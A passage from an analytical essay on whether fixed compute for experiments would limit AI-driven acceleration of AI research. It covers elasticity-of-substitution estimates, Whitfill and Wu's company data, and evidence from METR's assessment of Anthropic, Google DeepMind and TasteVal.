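| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 66x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 316x | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0 gives a speed between 2.4x and 3.2x. These values will therefore be hard to distinguish using data from ordinary companies, whose mix of inputs changes fairly little, even though they lead to very different results once labour grows a thousandfold.

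The ceiling limits the pace of progress but not the total. If efficiency now triples every year, research at 5.7 times the speed would raise efficiency about 500-fold in a year, provided ideas did not get harder to find. But ideas do get harder to find, and a company already at its maximum speed can't speed up to compensate, so its progress slows.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips once AI systems can replace human researchers. Their conditions can be restated using r, the returns to software research that Ho discusses:

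| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − α) × r is above 1, so r must exceed 2 if the weights are equal |
| Below 1 | Only if a human team of constant size would also produce accelerating progress |

Whitfill and Wu consider the exception in the last row fairly implausible. If they are right, an elasticity below 1 would rule out endless acceleration, but a company with an elasticity of 0.91 could still speed up several hundredfold before nearing the ceiling.

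### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research needs both thinking and data from experiments, and that the two are probably complements. If so, a software-driven acceleration would last only until an AI company needed more chips to run more experiments.

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. They write that this value would make an acceleration die out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but they don't show the calculation. Davidson's attempt to reconstruct it, with ρ rounded to −0.4, gives the 5.7x ceiling. That ceiling limits the speed of progress and doesn't by itself imply that total progress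 would stop short of tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that, among the areas of software they studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about 3–4x a year. This fits their view, but it would also fit Ho's, in which larger training runs raised the value of older discoveries. They add that earlier automation of programming had not dramatically accelerated science, though they wrote before AI companies began reporting large speed-ups from coding agents. They admit that all this evidence is of low quality, and conclude only that an explosion driven by software alone should be considered unlikely by default.

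One of Davidson's objections to using the manufacturing figure is that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two in the underlying studies. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks, which would bring ρ close to 0. That seems optimistic for changes that researchers have to test with long training runs, since thinking faster doesn't shorten a run on the same chips.

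Davidson's objection about the quality of labour is more persuasive. Manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster a company would progress if its researchers were all as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. With ρ = −0.4, the manufacturing figure, even unlimited labour couldn't achieve that. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, the manufacturing figure misses much of what better researchers could add.

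Economists' estimates of ρ, as Davidson understands them, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds of about 2x to 100x. He also thinks a maximum below 10x is implausible for AI research and one below 30x is somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This argument rests on his intuition about the maximum speed, which is the quantity in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

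He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and says the exact value within that range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives results that already differ by a factor of three between the two ends of the range when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

His 10–40% chance of software alone raising effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year already allows for compute bottlenecks. At 3x a year, that much progress takes about 10.5 years, so to fit it into one year, research would have to average 10.5 times its current speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, this is impossible if ρ is below about −0.3. At ρ = −0.2 it would take about 1,000 times today's labour, and more if ideas got harder to find. At Ho's estimate of 10x a year, research would only have to run 5 times faster, which is almost exactly the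 maximum for an elasticity of 0.7. Two people could therefore agree on the elasticity and still disagree about the explosion if they assume different rates of progress.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one estimated from data on AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

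Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 1 uses twice as much compute per researcher, so it still spends the same share of its budget on each. With an elasticity of 0.5 it uses about 1.4 times as much, and with an elasticity of 2 it uses four times as much. The elasticity is therefore the slope of the line when compute per researcher is plotted against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales.

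This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes and fixed compute puts no ceiling on the progress that extra researchers can bring. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing research compute by training compute, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers brings no more progress unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

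The same company decisions can suggest that more researchers can or can't make up for fixed compute, depending on whether compute is measured in FLOP or in experiments of a fixed size relative to the largest training run. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, the largest run grows 100-fold, and a company buys 100 times as much research compute per researcher. Measured in FLOP, compute per researcher rose 100-fold when the price fell tenfold, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2. But an experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run now takes 100 times as many FLOP, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 0.

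The choice between the two results depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. In an early version of the work, Whitfill and Wu said that if they had to choose, they would pick the near-frontier result, because the size of training runs should not have affected the estimate if FLOP were the right measure. The later paper says it is not obvious which version is correct.

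Missing data particularly weakens the near-frontier result. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. Because they calculated research compute from training compute and then controlled for training compute, the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute, not on independent information about how many experiments companies ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed a lot.

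The ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which would make the rest nine times as large as the final runs, rather than a third as large. Such an error could bias the elasticity if it grew or shrank over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

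| Data or method | Elasticity, compute in FLOP | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the variants as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is below 1, which makes compute and labour complements. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 330x. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to exclude a value below 1. The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is therefore less secure than the main estimate suggests.

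Falling prices may not have been the main reason companies bought more compute, either. Over the same decade, their models began to earn money and investors became willing to pay for enormous numbers of chips. Part of the apparent response to cheap compute may be growth in budgets and ambitions.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham similarly wrote that the evidence for bottlenecks in experiments, data or other inputs was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

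### Converting researchers' guesses into exponents

People who work on AI sometimes guess how much faster or slower research would go with a different amount of compute. If research speed is proportional to K^e, where K is the amount of compute, each guess implies a value for e.

Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 about having more chips for experiments, Sholto Douglas said the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Patel, the host, called this an elasticity of 0.5, but those figures imply log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. Greenblatt's guess that progress would halve with a fifth of the compute implies an elasticity of log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. A reader of an early version of Whitfill and Wu guessed that doubling Anthropic's chips would speed up its research by only 1.18x, compared with 1.5x for doubling its researchers.

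| Guess | Exponent on compute | Speed-up from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, Gemini programme | 0.70 | 1.62x |
| Greenblatt, human researchers | 0.43 | 1.35x |
| Greenblatt, AI researchers | 0.78 | 1.72x |
| Reader, Anthropic | 0.24 | 1.18x |

Greenblatt's exponent is much larger for automated research because an automated team that loses four-fifths of its compute loses researchers as well as experiments.

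Greenblatt checked his guess against figures derived from a survey for the *AI 2027* forecast, which imply an exponent of 0.43 for experiment compute and 0.32 for the number of AI researchers working in parallel. The exponent for researchers is low because a large team duplicates work and can't do every task at once. If both inputs fall to a fifth, research slows by a factor of 5^(0.43 + 0.32), or about 3.3. He rounded this up to 3.5, partly because he expects experiments to matter more once labour is plentiful.

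Under the same exponents, an automated company would progress fastest by using 0.43/0.75, or 57%, of its research compute for experiments and the other 43% to run AI researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from Douglas's remark. It argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not researchers, so running AI researchers whose ideas are no better than those of the best humans would waste chips. It guesses, very roughly, that companies use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and only 10% for experiments.

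That conclusion goes further than Douglas did. He told Patel that more people would obviously help, and that automating his engineering tasks would dramatically speed up research. He described the Gemini team as limited more by compute and taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) than by engineering work. Many competent AI engineers might therefore add little, while AI researchers with better judgement could get more progress from the same experiments.

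These exponents indicate how much compute matters at the current mix of inputs, which corresponds to the weight α in the formula. They don't measure how well labour can replace compute. Douglas's 0.70 is compatible with an elasticity of exactly 1 and a weight of 0.70 on compute, but also with other combinations. If there were a ceiling, the exponent on labour would keep falling and the exponent on compute would keep rising as labour grew and compute stayed fixed. A single guess about today's companies isn't enough to tell whether that would happen.

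### The return to research when compute is fixed

In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated how much including compute changes the usual estimates of r. They used OpenAI's growth rates after the release of ChatGPT, when staff grew about 2.3x a year and spending on compute about 3.7x. They assumed that software efficiency grew about 3x a year. In natural logarithms, which make the rates easy to compare, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1.

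If labour were the only input to research, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is enough for acceleration. But compute was also growing, at a rate of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its exponent. Total research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15, which lowers r to 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

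Holding compute fixed has a larger effect. Only the labour part of research input can then grow, and with an elasticity of substitution of 1, its exponent is about a third. This divides the effective return by three, to about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers and got higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Dividing these by three gives 0.63 and 0.42. Even the top of the range for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07.

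The two-thirds share also lowers the ceilings in Davidson's model, which assumes equal weights. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the ceiling is (2/3)^(1/ρ), or 2.8x instead of 5.7x at ρ = −0.4, and 7.6x instead of 32x at ρ = −0.2. Davidson considers the weights less important than ρ, but this change alone would put the lower end of his preferred range below 10x, which he considers the minimum plausible ceiling.

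Compute's share of spending is uncertain. OpenAI's reported 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute gives 59%. The figure is about 75% if we include stock given to employees, count only research staff and use a broader measure of research. The correction is therefore a factor of between 2.4 and 4. The reader who made the guess about Anthropic also doubted that exponents can be inferred from spending shares. That guess implies that researchers matter more than twice as much as chips, even though Anthropic spends more on chips.

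Ho and Whitfill warn that their estimates of r could be too low because they leave out research from universities and other companies. This research probably grows more slowly than research at the leading companies, so including it would reduce measured growth in inputs and raise r.

A more fundamental objection to dividing by three is that better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues. Each doubling of efficiency could then double both AI labour and the number of experiments. Total research input would also double, and progress would accelerate whenever r is above 1, whatever the elasticity of substitution. In a discussion of the early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, one co-author accepted this. The argument doesn't hold if only near-frontier experiments count.

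Tadepalli's own model concerns a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI systems can't yet do. He objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones, because enough first-year computer science students would then match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research accelerates only if AI systems take over the remaining human tasks and become cheaper to run, both quickly enough. He uses the GATE model's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which comes from Epoch AI, and tests values from 0 to 0.83.

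Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, a figure he says is not a probability. The elasticity in his model measures how well AI systems can substitute for human researchers. Varying it explained only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but this doesn't show how well researchers can make up for missing experiments, because he deliberately left experiment compute out of the model. Adding a shortage of experiments could only make acceleration harder.

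The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli's central value is about 2.5x a year, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. He combined four estimates to get this value. One is based on the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, which are only about 9% a year. That estimate alone would give a return of about 0.1. If gains from larger training runs account for much of the measured progress, the efficiency condition could fail even in a model where compute doesn't limit experiments.

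### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on existing data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would train models with different combinations of algorithms and data to measure how much progress comes from each, much as Patel and Han later did. Another would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to larger ones. The most direct would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software.

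Randomly assigning compute budgets would solve a problem with the company data, which is that the most ambitious companies may both buy more chips and hire better people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying research labour as well, which is necessary to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other. They recognise this would be expensive, and propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

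The survey would be cheap, but doubling is too small a change to separate the values of ρ that matter. If the weights are equal and doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, then doubling either input alone gives a speed-up of 1.41x when ρ is 0, 1.40x when ρ is −0.2, and 1.38x when ρ is −0.4. Managers could not estimate the speed-up precisely enough to tell these apart. Questions about a tenfold increase in one input would work better, since the answers would be 3.2x, 2.8x and 2.4x, but managers would have to imagine a company very different from the one they know.

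An AI company could test a wider range by giving some teams 1,000 times as many AI agents as others, with the same compute for experiments. The formula predicts speed-ups of 4.9x, 10x or 32x for the same three values of ρ. This test would address Davidson's complaint about extrapolating from small changes. The compute to run the agents would have to come from a separate budget, so that adding agents did not reduce the number of experiments. The result would apply only to agents of that quality, and a small speed-up could mean that the agents had bad judgement rather than that experiments were scarce.

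The length of the trial would matter too. A team that loses most of its compute for a month will probably run smaller versions of the experiments it had already planned. Over several years, it might develop methods that need fewer experiments, which is the kind of adjustment Davidson expects to weaken the bottleneck. Testing whether the resulting improvements work in the largest models would require training runs of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

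## What AI labs' use of AI in research shows so far

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research, so their recent progress gives some indication of what this added labour can achieve. It should bring a modest speed-up that levels off if progress depends mainly on compute for experiments, whereas progress should keep getting faster if labour can replace experiments. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, neither of which held its compute fixed while automating research.

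### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x).

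Other ways of analysing the data gave METR estimates between 1.1x and 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

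METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7x. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most want to see to judge whether compute limits research.

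METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest explanation, did not cause the acceleration. This makes older scale-dependent innovations an unlikely cause too, because steady growth in compute raises their value at a steady rate, which can't account for a doubling of the pace. The new improvements could still be ones that help only in large training runs.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a near-term compute limit, but only for a company that keeps buying chips.

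### Late adoption of reinforcement learning

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models also began to improve roughly twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original rate.

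If so, much of the acceleration came from adopting a known method and is weak evidence about AI research labour. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI causes most of the acceleration today, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess. A second doubling at Anthropic would be hard to explain this way.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

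Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers if METR is right about both the speed-up and its main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

Cotra measures capability by effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, effective compute grew 16-fold a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 256-fold growth a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 64-fold, which is three fourfold gains in a year instead of one. Cotra puts the required speed-up in algorithmic progress at about 2.5–3x, and widens this to 2–3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

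Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithmic progress and that their elasticity of substitution is 1. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a 2–3x speed-up requires 4–9x as much labour. She raises this to perhaps 10x because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x.

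The elasticity is the quantity in dispute, however. The table applies the equal-weight formula from the previous section to other values of ρ, assuming that experiment compute grew no faster than before:

| ρ | Labour needed for a 2x speed-up in algorithmic progress | For 2.5x | For 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| −0.2 | 4.5x | 7.7x | 12x |
| −0.4 | 5.2x | 11x | 22x |
| −1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

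If the staff's 12x is right, the formula gives a speed-up of 3.5x at ρ = 0 and 2.6x at ρ = −0.4. Cotra's estimate is too rough to show which value is closer, although research could speed up without limit at ρ = 0 and by at most 5.7x at ρ = −0.4. Anthropic's progress is evidence against a very tight limit such as ρ = −1, but even that value would fit the low end of METR's range. If the overall pace rose only 1.3x, and algorithms and training compute had contributed equally before, then algorithmic progress sped up about 1.6x, which requires four times the labour at ρ = −1.

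The 12x figure may also be too high. A true 12x uplift would be worth as much as having every employee do 12 hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt used this definition to assess a claimed 4x uplift and considered even that very unlikely.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

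In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

Google's engineers produce code much faster, but its models improve at the same rate as before, and a model does unusually well when Google puts more compute into it. This is roughly what we would expect if compute limited progress. But progress could look the same if Google were short of human attention. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so research labour may have grown much less than the amount of code.

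A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could be supplying the extra research input that Google needs to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find, or the situation may have changed since October. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence of acceleration because it is not a measurement.

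### Using less compute for experiments

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

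Coding speed is a poor guide to how fast research would progress with fixed hardware. If coding took 40% of the time on a project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish about 1.7 times as fast, but its experiments would use just as many chip-hours. A company with a fixed stock of chips would soon have more experiments ready than it could run. At that point, learning the same amount from fewer experiments would help it more than faster coding.

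*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly by giving AI models eight new, open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming in every run, so differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of real time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

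The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the experiment compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

If each problem took a fixed amount of experimentation, no matter who designed the experiments, the multiplier would stay close to 1. A value of 2.3 means that better judgement replaced more than half of the compute in these tasks, although the confidence interval includes much smaller savings. A company with a fixed number of chips would in effect have 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. That would speed up research by about 1.4x under Greenblatt's guess about how research speed depends on compute, and by 1.8x under Sholto Douglas's. Across the whole confidence interval, the two guesses give speed-ups of between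 1.1x and 2.8x.

The trend could matter more than the current figure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued for a year, the multiplier would rise 16-fold. But the models' final scores still double only about every 14.6 months.

Both trends can be real if scores rise slowly with compute. Suppose an expert's score rises one point each time compute doubles. A model that scores one point higher at every budget needs half the compute to match the expert, and a model that scores three points higher needs an eighth. Modest improvements in results can therefore translate into large savings in compute. Those savings are real if a company wants to reach a known result with less compute, but they exaggerate how much better a result the model can get with the whole budget.

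TasteVal's experiments were also small. Forty H100-hours at 40% of peak speed is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than the training in the original transformer paper used and about a fiftieth of the median in Barnett's catalogue of compute-heavy innovations. TasteVal shows that AI can choose small experiments well, but it doesn't test whether their results would hold in a model trained with a million times more compute.

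### Tuning small training runs

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people and AI worked together to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

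Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models on one task, but the comparison measures savings in human time. The compute savings come from the faster script, which lets the same chips do more training. Like the gains from FlashAttention and AlphaEvolve, these savings are easy to confirm, but the speed of the chips limits them.

Changes to how a model learns are harder to confirm in a small run. METR (2026) included a task involving such changes in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. The task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The optimizer Muon first became widely known through the original contest, and researchers still dispute its advantage in larger models. An agent's record in a small model would likewise not show whether its changes help larger ones.

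### Growth in experiment compute

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out another possible cause, faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this growth was a major cause. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

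He uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour and K is research compute. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's guess of 80% by labour's 55% share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour.

Tadepalli has no figures for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, so he infers it from the company's incentives. Chips are expensive, and Anthropic also needs them for customers and for training, so it may have expanded research compute by less than the model assumes. The staff's reports also suggest this. If labour and compute had both risen 12-fold, the formula would predict algorithmic progress 12 times as fast, far above Cotra's 2–3x. Either the staff overestimate their uplift, or compute grew by less than labour did.

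The division of credit between AI labour and compute matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which, as Cotra explains, sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The division would also affect how well a cap on research compute could slow AI development. If extra experiments supplied nearly half of the acceleration, a cap would remove that part even if AI labour kept growing.

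Anthropic has published a little about how it uses its compute. On 17 September 2026, it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate compute. According to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the two percentages are comparable, the work that Claude leads uses proportionally less compute than the rest. AI may have first taken over the tasks that need few experiments. If so, the next stages of automation would depend more on compute than the early ones did.

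Total compute grew. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about 3x a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how fast experiment compute grew. Steady fourfold annual growth would not by itself make progress accelerate, but moving chips from serving customers to research could.

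Progress at a company that multiplies its compute every year can't show what would happen if its compute stopped growing. Anthropic's acceleration could mean that labour replaced compute or, equally, that labour made good use of new compute. Google's steady pace could mean that experiments were scarce or that its AI added little useful labour. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study a company that keeps its number of chips fixed, or use randomly assigned compute budgets like those Ho and Whitfill proposed.

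If Anthropic disclosed its experiment compute, much faster progress there could still rule out some of the tighter limits. For example, if labour and compute have equal weights, a speed-up of more than 5.7x without faster growth in experiment compute would rule out the manufacturing elasticity. Cotra's estimate of 2–3x is well below that.
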